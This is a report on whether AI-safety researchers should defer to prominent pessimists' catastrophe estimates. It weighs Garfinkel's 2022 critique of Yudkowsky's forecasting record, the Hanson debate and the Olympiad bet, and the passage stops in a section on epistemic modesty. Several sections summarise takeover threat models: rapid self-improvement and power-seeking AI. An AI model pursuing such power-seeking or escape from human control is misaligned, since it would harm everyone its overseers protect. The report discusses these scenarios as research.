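# Deference to senior figures and the status cost of disagreeing about AI catastrophe estimates

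## Who the senior pessimists are and what it means to defer to them

AI safety is research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field often state a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, which they call p(doom) and this report calls a catastrophe estimate. Few people work out this number from scratch. Many take it partly from a small group of prominent thinkers who have studied the question for years, some of whom consider catastrophe nearly certain. Since 2022, people in the field have argued openly about whether it is sensible to defer to these thinkers. A related worry is that less established researchers could lose status by stating a different number in public.

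### The people and their numbers

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher born in 1979, founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued against giving his estimates special weight, but named him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about AI risk, and guessed that nobody has spent longer thinking about it. Yudkowsky also created LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion happens, and wrote the long series of essays from which its users take much of their vocabulary. Newcomers who disagree with him therefore often do so on a site he founded, using terms its readers learned from him. Garfinkel had come across the idea that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person able to think clearly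 about AI risk, but also thought that some critics dismissed Yudkowsky too quickly for lacking conventional credentials.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying in public that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, had a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone on Earth. He recalls that a decade earlier his figure was around 50%. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a former Google engineer, holds a similar view: he puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Together they wrote a 2025 bestseller arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, list admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon to the computer scientist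 Yoshua Bengio. (So8res is Soares's forum name.)

MIRI's position as an organisation is conditional. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, with anything like present methods. Someone who accepts a 95% chance of extinction on that condition, but sees only an even chance that anyone builds such a system this century, would put the chance of extinction by this route this century at about 48%.

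Other respected figures give lower numbers, though for somewhat different events and time spans. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three most cited living AI scientists, has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments. Bensinger and colleagues also quote him saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%, without specifying a time span. A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, a figure Tom's Hardware used in its headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In 2022, Garfinkel leaned towards a low-to-middle single-digit percentage chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century.

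People also defer to more hopeful figures. The best known is probably Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. In *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a winter-solstice gathering, the speaker professes to hate the pessimists' talk of "death with dignity", then adds, "Officially I agree with a lot of other bright people". Those people are Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who think humanity's chances are pretty good. By saying "officially", the speaker openly acknowledges taking this view from them.

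### Where the discussion happens

Much of the field's research and argument appears on three connected websites, often without being published in a journal. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, whose members use probability theory and psychology to try to reason better. The Alignment Forum, its sister site, carries more technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI risk among its main concerns.

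Readers vote on posts and individual comments, and the totals appear publicly beside the author's name. Votes also add to each user's running score, called karma. The anniversary post by Yudkowsky and colleagues showed 526 points. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), a guide to deference by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, had 107, while one reader's long reply had 45 and Cotton-Barratt's answer to that reply had 8. A journal referee's doubts about a famous author usually stay in a file, whereas doubts posted on these sites remain public, with a score and often the doubter's real name attached.

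### The posts of spring 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or survive, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit of dignity, even though the outlook stays almost as bad.

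The post's date, and a teasing final exchange about whether the whole thing was a joke, left readers unsure how seriously to take it. A MIRI colleague replied, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that only the title and that last exchange were jokes, and that MIRI did not dictate its researchers' estimates. Five of them had answered a survey the year before, and their figures for existential catastrophe from AI were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The post drew more than 500 comments. In one of the most prominent, the commenter profanely refused to adopt the "dignity" attitude whatever the odds, but did not dispute the probability itself.

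Cotton-Barratt's guide followed on 12 May. On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) set out the reasons for his pessimism in *AGI Ruin* as a numbered list of "lethalities". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) He calls the problem lethally difficult even though he would settle for a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. With existing techniques, he says, nobody is on course to get even a significant chance of any survivors. He supposes that people could build a safe superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. People would normally learn what belongs in such a textbook by failing repeatedly, but he argues that the first failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The builders must therefore succeed on what he calls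 the "first critical try".

Two responses were circulating on the forums by 19 June. In one, Christiano went through the points on which he agreed and disagreed with the list of lethalities. In the other, Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's record of technology forecasts gave people no reason to defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject at length. His complaint was largely about Yudkowsky's readers, since he added that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference, had laid out his reasoning so that others could judge it, and had often expressed concern about people deferring too much.

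### Two kinds of deferring

Cotton-Barratt defines deferring as adopting someone else's view over your own, or instead of forming one, and distinguishes two kinds by the reason for doing it. Epistemic deferring means giving another person's view more weight because you think they are in a position to know better, as when a client accepts a lawyer's reading of a contract. Deferring to authority means going along with a view because a social contract calls for it, as when an employee puts up a fire alarm because the boss said so. The alternative is to hold your own view in the first case and to act on your own conscience in the second.

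People can, in principle, work from a leader's assumption without believing it. A researcher can join a project whose leaders assume that catastrophe is likely, tell them she thinks it unlikely, and still do the job well. In practice, though, a boss often does know more, so people can come to believe an assumption they adopted to get the work done. Cotton-Barratt also describes people who take on a high-status person's opinion in order to be accepted. They can always explain this as respect for expertise, since the high-status person may well have some.

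His argument for epistemic deferring is that on most questions you can find some person or group whose judgement would beat yours if they had the facts you have. If you want only accuracy and are willing to put in the effort to find out what they think, he says you should defer to them. Often those conditions hold only in part, and then partial deference makes sense. He recommends deferring most clearly to beginners in subjects with agreed measures of progress, and is less sure what to advise in subjects without them. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe seems to lack such measures, which may be why his general argument settles so little here.

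He also warns that deference works badly when little information passes between the two people. This applies especially to deferring to famous thinkers. In the extreme case, someone defers to what they imagine an expert would say, based on an article they once read. A reader who knows Yudkowsky only from "Death with Dignity" is in roughly this position.

Deferring also differs from epistemic modesty, the position that people should usually adopt the weighted view of the relevant experts over their own impression. *Epistemic deference*, a short note on Issa Rice's website, points out that a modest person averages many opinions, whereas a deferential person can follow a single thinker and end up with a very immodest belief. The note lists ways of choosing whom to trust: checking a random part of their argument closely, looking at their bets and predictions, seeing how they perform in a familiar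 field, or watching whom other clever people trust. The last takes by far the least effort and leaves the judgment about whom to trust to someone else.

### What a single number conceals

Hanna, a hypothetical researcher, is a year into the field. From her own evidence and reasoning, setting aside everyone else's opinion, she estimates a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. This is her independent impression. But she knows that able people give much higher figures, and after taking that into account she arrives at 25%, which is her all-things-considered view.

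Nobody who hears Hanna say "25%" can tell how she got there, or that her own estimate is 5%. If she combines opinions by a weighted average, she reaches 25% by giving about 22% of the weight to a single thinker who says 95% and keeping the rest for herself. She also reaches it by giving half the weight to a panel of experts whose average is 45%. In the first case she is deferring to one pessimist, and in the second she is closer to a modest averager.

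If Hanna is deciding whether to change careers, she should act on the 25%, because it takes in everything she knows. If her colleagues want to learn what her own reasoning adds to theirs, they need the 5%. Confusion starts when people don't say which kind of number they are giving. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, remarked in the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people differ in which of the two they report, so comparing their public statements can mislead. Hinton's two figures seem to be an example of the gap, since he offered one as a reasonable number for governments and the other as what he actually thinks.

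People in this community use a third term, "inside view", for a worked-out model of one's own that supports a conclusion without relying on deference. Hanna has an inside view if she can explain, step by step, how a dangerous system might come about and why people would probably catch it in time. If her 5% is only a hunch, it is an independent impression but not an inside view. Forecasters instead use "inside view" to mean reasoning from the particulars of a case, and "outside view" to mean reasoning from how similar cases have turned out.

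### Speaking up, leaving and staying

Suppose Hanna is wondering whether to post her 5% estimate. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two main ways people respond to decline in firms and organisations. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches brands or a member resigns. Voice means staying and trying to change things by speaking up. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice a chance to work.

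Among people who estimate AI risk, voice means publicly stating an estimate higher or lower than a respected person's. Saying 5% among Yudkowsky's admirers is voice, and so is saying 95% in an office where everyone follows Christiano. The status cost is the standing, attention or opportunities a person expects to lose by doing so. Hanna can avoid it by staying and keeping quiet, but her silence will look much like agreement to others.

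### Why nobody can be scored yet

With most forecasts, we can eventually see who deserved to be believed by comparing predictions with outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often events occur is called calibration. We cannot check estimates of AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has happened, and if one does, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. A person who gives a high figure without a date cannot be shown wrong as long as a catastrophe could still happen.

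Even when extinction forecasts have deadlines, one uneventful year does little to show which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 10%, and for simplicity that each spreads the risk evenly over the decade. The first gives humanity about a 93% chance of surviving any given year, and the second about 99%. A reader who began evenly split between them would, after one uneventful year, still give the first about 49%. If both forecasters think the danger lies mainly in the later years, that small shift mostly disappears.

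The two sides also disagree about what would count as evidence in the meantime. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that many of the problems that matter will not appear naturally until systems are already dangerous, so he takes little reassurance from good behaviour before that point, including in today's weaker systems, which others could use to revise their estimates. Anyone who wants a track record has to look at the same people's older predictions on questions that have since been settled, and Garfinkel looked for predictions of this kind.

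## The 2022 argument that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no extra weight

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, published his post on the EA Forum on 19 June 2022. He wrote most of it after "Death with Dignity" appeared, because he thought many people were now more frightened than they needed to be. He discussed how much people should raise their own estimates of the risk on learning that Yudkowsky, specifically, expects everyone to die, and mostly left aside whether Yudkowsky is right about AI.

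### The argument and Garfinkel's reasons for making it

Set out in steps, the argument of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* is:

1. People give Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight because he has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and because he developed many of the early arguments.
2. A person's past forecasts on similar questions are also evidence about how far to trust their present ones.
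3. Yudkowsky's past forecasts about dangerous technology include several that were dramatic, confident, and either wrong or poorly supported.
4. This record counts against him at least as much as his experience and originality count in his favour.
5. People should therefore give his estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel's conclusion still gives Yudkowsky's estimate some weight. Suppose a reader averages the estimates of ten well-informed people, nine of whom say 15% while Yudkowsky says 95%. With equal weights the average is 23%, eight points higher than it would be without Yudkowsky. Counting him three times raises it to 35%, and Garfinkel objects only to this further twelve-point increase.

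He thought even an equal-weight average was far from ideal, since some people deserve more trust than others and the people who choose to study AI risk may lean towards high estimates from the start. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he did not claim that his forecasting record was better than Yudkowsky's. He considered even his own single-digit estimate extremely high for a danger of this kind.

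Garfinkel thought that exaggerated fear does damage. People may neglect other dangers, including other ways AI could go wrong. Some become anxious and isolated, and outsiders may decide that the whole community is irrational or cultish and stay away from important work. He later added that someone convinced of imminent doom might do something drastic and harmful. He worried most about newcomers, because they tend to defer to famous people and may not know how widely opinions in the field differ. One relative newcomer commented that they had wondered why near-certain predictions of doom met so little resistance, and had attributed it to reverence for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel also suspected that some people absorbed Yudkowsky's confidence from others who were deferring to him.

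His main evidence that deference was at work was the reaction to "Death with Dignity". He said the essay contained no substantial new argument for doom, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect under another name. A MIRI employee answered that the essay followed hundreds of thousands of words of published debate in late 2021, in which Yudkowsky had explained at length why he thought alignment was hard. Another reader doubted that many people had got through those debates, which were long and badly organised and had no summaries. Nobody in the exchange had figures on who had read them, so it is hard to say how many readers Yudkowsky had persuaded and how many simply trusted him.

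### Two predictions that failed

Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010". He thought it was virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse it, and that civilisation would either create superintelligence or wipe itself out. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute originally aimed to build a superintelligence before anyone built the nanotechnology.

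The date was wrong. The other half of the forecast, that nanotechnology would probably end in extinction if it came first, is untested because the technology has not arrived. The MIRI employee defended this half, arguing that some people would want to destroy the world if they had a tool that could build almost anything. The employee also said that Yudkowsky's date was about as overconfident as that of Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject, whose estimate at the time was 2013.

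One commenter wondered whether survival can ever count against a forecast of doom, since nobody would be around to notice if the forecast had come true. Another replied with an example in which you and a friend are tied up in a room, and the friend is 99% sure that a device in the corner is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off every minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, the commenter argued, you should stop believing him. The first commenter conceded the point. The problem hardly arises for nanotechnology, because anyone alive in 2010 could see that the machines did not exist.

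Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last updated the essay, and the MIRI employee said that he had written most of it at 17. One critic of Garfinkel's post compared citing the essay to digging up someone's high-school essays. The critic listed some of their own teenage opinions, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice and granted that the example might be unfair. But he replied that few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation and spend years of their working life on the problem. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to the present one. That similarity makes the old forecast relevant, but it is still one forecast by a very young man, and a forecaster's habits can change a lot over two decades.

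The other clear failure concerns AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its "final stage AI" would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute was also planning a programming language, Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. By 2005 Yudkowsky was telling prospective recruits that his latest theory might allow a few brilliant people to do the job. Garfinkel admitted that he had only skimmed or not properly read some of the technical papers behind these plans, and he judged them mainly by the lack of later work building on them.

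Nobody at the institute built such an AI, so this forecast was wrong too. Its defenders pointed out that the 2001 passage describes the date as "only a guess" and as heavily dependent on funding. The MIRI employee still thought the forecast was foreseeably overconfident, and called it very dumb to expect the institute's first untested idea to work. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thought at the time that the premise of Flare was ludicrous, but said that almost no effort went into Flare.

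Another commenter thought one of these early dates deserved praise. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that would go on to transcend humanity. The commenter argued that almost everyone else at the time would have given this practically no chance of happening in the 2020s, and that AI now looked likely to get there in that decade. AI progress up to December 2026 has strengthened this defence. But it doesn't support the belief that a handful of people at one small institute would succeed, and between 1999 and 2001 the best guess had moved about ten years in the wrong direction.

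### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. The exchange, which fills 741 pages in book form, is called the FOOM debate, after a word for the sudden explosion in ability that Yudkowsky expected. In his typical scenario, a small programming team working in a basement finds some deep new insights and uses them to build an AI smart enough to rewrite its own code. The AI then improves itself repeatedly until it far surpasses humanity. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and what Hanson called "content", roughly data.

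Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky, when pressed, suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. But in a footnote he quotes a milder statement, in which Yudkowsky said that much growth in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (a hundredfold to a millionfold) before nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel accepted that the larger figure was probably not a considered estimate, but he thought the forecast was extreme on either reading and needed very strong support.

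Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's supporting arguments weak. Yudkowsky had argued that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated compared with a computer operating system, that a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, and that natural selection produced the human mind even though it is a simple process. Garfinkel argued that even if the genome argument is right, and ten million lines of code would be enough to train a system with all of one person's abilities, the training could still require an enormous amount of computing power. In that case, a clever team in a basement would fail.

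The basement has so far proved the least accurate part of the scenario. The leading AI systems of December 2026 come from large companies that use huge numbers of chips and vast amounts of data, and AI became commercially important long before anything like a takeover. Hanson was closer on both counts. The MIRI employee conceded much of this, saying that Yudkowsky had put too much probability on clean, understandable routes to AGI and too little on messy ones that rely on brute force, and so had probably underestimated how much computing power AGI would need and overestimated the importance of self-improvement. The employee also marked him down relative to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Dario Amodei for failing to foresee the success of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on which current AI relies.

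Other parts of Yudkowsky's view have proved more accurate. Gwern pointed out that very simple, general designs that fit in a few dozen lines of code now solve problems in many fields and have absorbed whole specialities. Hanson had expected a good AI to need many separate modules. He had also praised CYC, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel describes as a clear dead end. Christiano thought progress had so far looked more like the gradual development across many developers that Hanson predicted, but that Hanson's predictions about when AI would arrive looked bad.

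The central claim, that AI will at some point improve itself so quickly that it leaves everyone behind, remains open. AI systems now do some of the work of developing their successors, as Yudkowsky expected, but they do it inside large companies, and no jump on the scale he described has followed. Garfinkel listed the debate among his "somewhat disputable" examples, and that label still fits the question of how sudden the final jump would be. Yudkowsky's predictions about small teams and small amounts of computing power now look much more like ordinary failed predictions.

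### Two arguments that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had oversold

The next two examples concern how strongly Yudkowsky believed certain arguments. No event has shown him wrong about either, so their value as evidence depends on whether the reader agrees with Garfinkel about the arguments.

By the early 2010s Yudkowsky had developed his main case that AI might destroy humanity. Garfinkel thought the case suggested a real risk but had too many gaps to justify the probability of roughly 50% that Yudkowsky gave at the time. It relied on a sudden takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which many researchers had since come to find less likely. A critic who put the chance of AI doom above 50% argued that the case didn't need such speed, because people would have too little time to correct a serious mistake whether the rise took a week or four years. In response,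 Garfinkel pointed to a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky had listed rapid gains in capability among three premises that together made unfriendly AI a critical problem. He also cited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drew heavily on Yudkowsky's work and discussed a fast takeoff before most other parts of the case.

The two were partly talking about different things. The critic thought the argument held for any takeoff lasting between a week and ten years, whereas the people who had grown doubtful mostly doubted the fastest part of that range. Garfinkel later said he should have put his claim more carefully. He meant that in the early or middle 2000s nobody had good enough reason to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet answered several possible arguments for a slower one.

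Gwern objected that most of the researchers who doubted Yudkowsky's position worked at organisations that would not exist without him. When Yudkowsky began in the 1990s, almost nobody took the danger seriously, but by 2022 a whole field did. It seemed perverse to Gwern to count a small retreat from Yudkowsky's position against him while ignoring the much larger movement towards it. Garfinkel replied with an imaginary forecaster who in 2020 gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and other people raise their estimates, though these stay much closer to 0% than to 50%. The forecaster warned of a real danger, but that doesn't show that 50% was a better estimate than theirs. Garfinkel's reply seems right to me. When people move towards a view, they show that they had underrated it, but they may still have good reason to stop well short of it.

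The other disputed example involves coherence arguments, which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, someone whose preferences between gambles obey a few consistency rules chooses as if maximising the average value of a numerical score, called a utility function. One such rule is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some people reasoned from this that a highly intelligent AI would be consistent and so would maximise some score, and that it would therefore seek power and resources, since those help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky presented a coherence argument near the start of an introductory talk in 2016.

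Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected that the theorem says almost nothing about how a system will behave, because any behaviour maximises some score. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a score that rewards twitching. Garfinkel found this convincing and concluded that Yudkowsky had greatly overestimated the argument. Shah then commented that there was a better way to read the talk. On this reading, people will build AI systems to get things done, those systems will probably have separate beliefs and goals, and they will be dangerous if the goals are bad. Shah had more sympathy for this version, though far less than Yudkowsky appeared to have. He thought the talk would probably lead listeners to the faulty version, as similar talk had once led him, but that a speaker with the better version in mind might have given the same talk by leaving out some detail. Garfinkel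 said afterwards that he might drop the example, which leaves it as the weakest of the six.

Readers also proposed an example of overconfidence from physics. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement really occurs, was obviously true to anyone who understood the basics. Christiano broadly agreed with him about the physics. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to treat many-worlds as being as certain as the claim that the Earth moves around the Sun, which would remain true even if our theories of physics turned out to be badly mistaken. A former professional physicist replied that many-worlds is unambiguously correct, so Yudkowsky deserved more credit for saying so without hedging.

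### Whether Yudkowsky has acknowledged the misses

Garfinkel's last example is how Yudkowsky responded to his failures. Garfinkel had found essays by Yudkowsky about his early mistakes and a general disavowal of his work from before 2003. But as Garfinkel remembered them, the essays were mainly about why Yudkowsky had taken so long to see misaligned AI as a danger. Garfinkel could find nothing in which Yudkowsky considered what a failed forecast of extinction by nanotechnology should teach him about forecasting extinction by AI, so he trusted Yudkowsky's present judgement less.

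The MIRI employee pointed to an essay series of about 20,000 words, with titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", and asked which specific error Yudkowsky still needed to write about. The critic who had made the high-school comparison added that Yudkowsky still believed the arguments behind the later examples, so he could hardly be expected to call them errors. Another reader replied that disavowing an old opinion does not remove the bad prediction from someone's record. That is true, but the disavowal still matters, because we have more reason to trust a forecaster who worked out what went wrong than one who blames bad luck and would make the same forecast again.

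Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of criticism in an essay on AI timelines in December 2021, six months before Garfinkel's post. In an imagined dialogue in the essay, he refers to his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected transcendent AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He grants that someone might think this relevant, but says he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. He adds that hardly anyone attached probabilities to such forecasts in 1999, and that it is unreasonable to hold a nineteen-year-old to standards he only worked out and taught to others later. He also credits his younger self with being wrong plainly enough to notice it, when he could have protected himself by giving a dignified, very wide range of dates.

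Yudkowsky openly admits the error and makes a good point about plain mistakes, but he attributes it to his youth and his method. Garfinkel was worried about the error's direction, since in both the old forecast and the current one, a new technology arrives suddenly and kills nearly everyone. The MIRI employee said that Yudkowsky denies any general tendency towards alarmism, and that two alarms in a lifetime are not many to generalise from.

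### What a hand-picked list can show

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey of Yudkowsky's record would surely make a better impression. He gave himself roughly a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in the post. He thought it was fair to select only the failures because so many people already respected Yudkowsky's record and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

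One reader explained the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose everyone considers Alice unusually moral, and someone hires an investigator to find every bad thing she has ever done. He will find some, but the list may well be shorter than you expected, in which case you should think better of Alice. To learn anything from the list, you need to know how hard the investigator looked and what the same search would have found about other people. Garfinkel did not compare Yudkowsky's record with anyone else's. In his reflections after the discussion, he explained that he had read many old papers and mailing lists some years earlier and had chosen the examples that came to mind first. He had originally meant to claim that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but realised he might not be able to defend this. When he repeated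 a version of the claim in the reflections, a commenter objected that both clear failures came from the same, very early stage.

Any comparison of track records would also have to account for how many bold claims each person has made. Ngo remarked that most people without a mixed record have never made any big claims. A search for dramatic errors will always find more of them among people who publish dramatic ideas. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought this was a poor guide to the accuracy of his numbers. He asked readers to imagine that Yudkowsky had never published a word, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into everyone's heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence on the world, Garfinkel argued, but we would have as much reason to trust his forecasts as we do now.

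In the same reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he had done little to show that Yudkowsky's misses at least cancelled out his experience and originality, which was the most important gap in the post's argument. He still thought they did, but wrote that he should either have defended this step or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. Without that step, the examples support only the weaker conclusion that readers should treat Yudkowsky's extreme confidence with caution. Several of Yudkowsky's defenders already agreed with that. One, who thought nobody had been more worth listening to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, also called him overconfident and advised readers to take away "we're probably doomed" but not a 99% chance of it.

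A month before Garfinkel, the LessWrong user Jotto999 (2022) complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky talked as if he had an excellent forecasting record when he had no real record. The post compares him to a financial pundit who constantly warns of trouble and takes the credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a reputation as a forecaster, a person must state forecasts in advance, with probabilities, and clearly enough that everyone can later agree on what happened. There must also be enough forecasts to rule out luck and selective memory.

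Yudkowsky had claimed, for instance, that he came off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate. He had also mocked users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, for changing their minds in predictable directions, but he had not entered his own forecasts for comparison. He avoided naming dates because he feared that any numbers he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and that talk of AI timelines was bad for people's mental health. He conceded, though, that he seemed to act as if he expected AGI well before 2050. Jotto999 replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who had spent years telling people they were doomed was not obviously protecting their mental health.

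By Jotto999's standard, Garfinkel's examples are not a track record either. He chose them in hindsight, few of them carry a probability, and he and his critics could not agree on how most of them had turned out. Together, the two posts give little reason to believe that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good, and not much more reason to believe that it is exceptionally bad. Jotto999 did praise Yudkowsky for properly testing some of his views, in a bet with Caplan and in forecasts that he and Christiano made about a mathematics competition.

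### The Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students have two days to solve six very hard problems. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how soon an AI could win a gold medal in it. Christiano (2022) recorded their estimates in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% that an AI would win gold under the contest's time limits by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%.

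Yudkowsky and Christiano also agreed in advance on how to keep score. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, which represents a doubling, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

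In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model had the same two four-and-a-half-hour sessions as human contestants, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also announced a gold. At first one commenter thought OpenAI's result did not quite meet the terms of the forecast. A public prediction market on the question climbed to 93% and later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

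Yudkowsky therefore won, by a likelihood ratio of about two. By the simplest rule, a reader who had trusted the two men equally on such questions should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Suppose this reader also averages the extinction estimates of two thinkers with the same records as these men. The one with Yudkowsky's record says 95% and the other says 20%. With equal weights the average is 57.5%. Doubling the weight of the first estimate raises it to 70%, which is a large change to base on a mathematics contest.

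Christiano originally suggested this doubling, but he moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that it was far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the question. The reader proposed raising Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% if he won, which would raise the average in the example from 57.5% to 58.4%.

The smaller change is easier to defend. The two-to-one ratio measures how well the two men forecast the Olympiad relative to each other. To apply it to extinction, we would have to assume that a gold medal was twice as likely if AI will kill everyone than if it will not, and there is no obvious reason to think so. Someone can expect AI to become superb at mathematics and also expect people to keep control of it. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano called the forecast mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little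 bearing on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress in competitive fields is usually gradual.

He did expect to learn something from it, though. Before the result, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky had long expected such a takeoff, which would leave people less time to make AI safe. The medal is therefore slight evidence for Yudkowsky's general picture, independent of his reputation.

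Some luck was also involved. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies' models solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved before. Christiano had separately given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had given no number for that, so the result could not favor either forecaster.

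Yudkowsky also beat only Christiano. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter who said 30% did better than either, beating Yudkowsky by nearly the same margin as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

A reader who began by trusting Christiano ten times as much as Yudkowsky would need to see Yudkowsky win four independent bets, each worth one bit of evidence, before trusting him more than Christiano. Christiano had hoped for a larger set of bets, and Yudkowsky had looked for events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth before 2045, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly collect any winnings before then unless the end of the world was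 already close. They had also searched for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

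## Whether accuracy or originality should earn a thinker more weight

Much of the argument under Garfinkel's post was about which of two kinds of thinker a reader should trust more, when both have studied the same question for years. One kind came up with many of the ideas that everyone now uses but often believed them too strongly, while the other added few ideas but gives probabilities that tend to be about right. The argument built on one from 2017 about how far people should trust their own judgement when able people disagree with them.

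### The case for epistemic modesty

In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis argued that on nearly every question you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally able person. He starts with a case in which Adam and Beatrice are looking at a tree. They have the same evidence, are equally good at judging it, and have told each other all their reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that the tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. Over ten thousand such disagreements, he would make smaller errors this way than by always siding with one of them.

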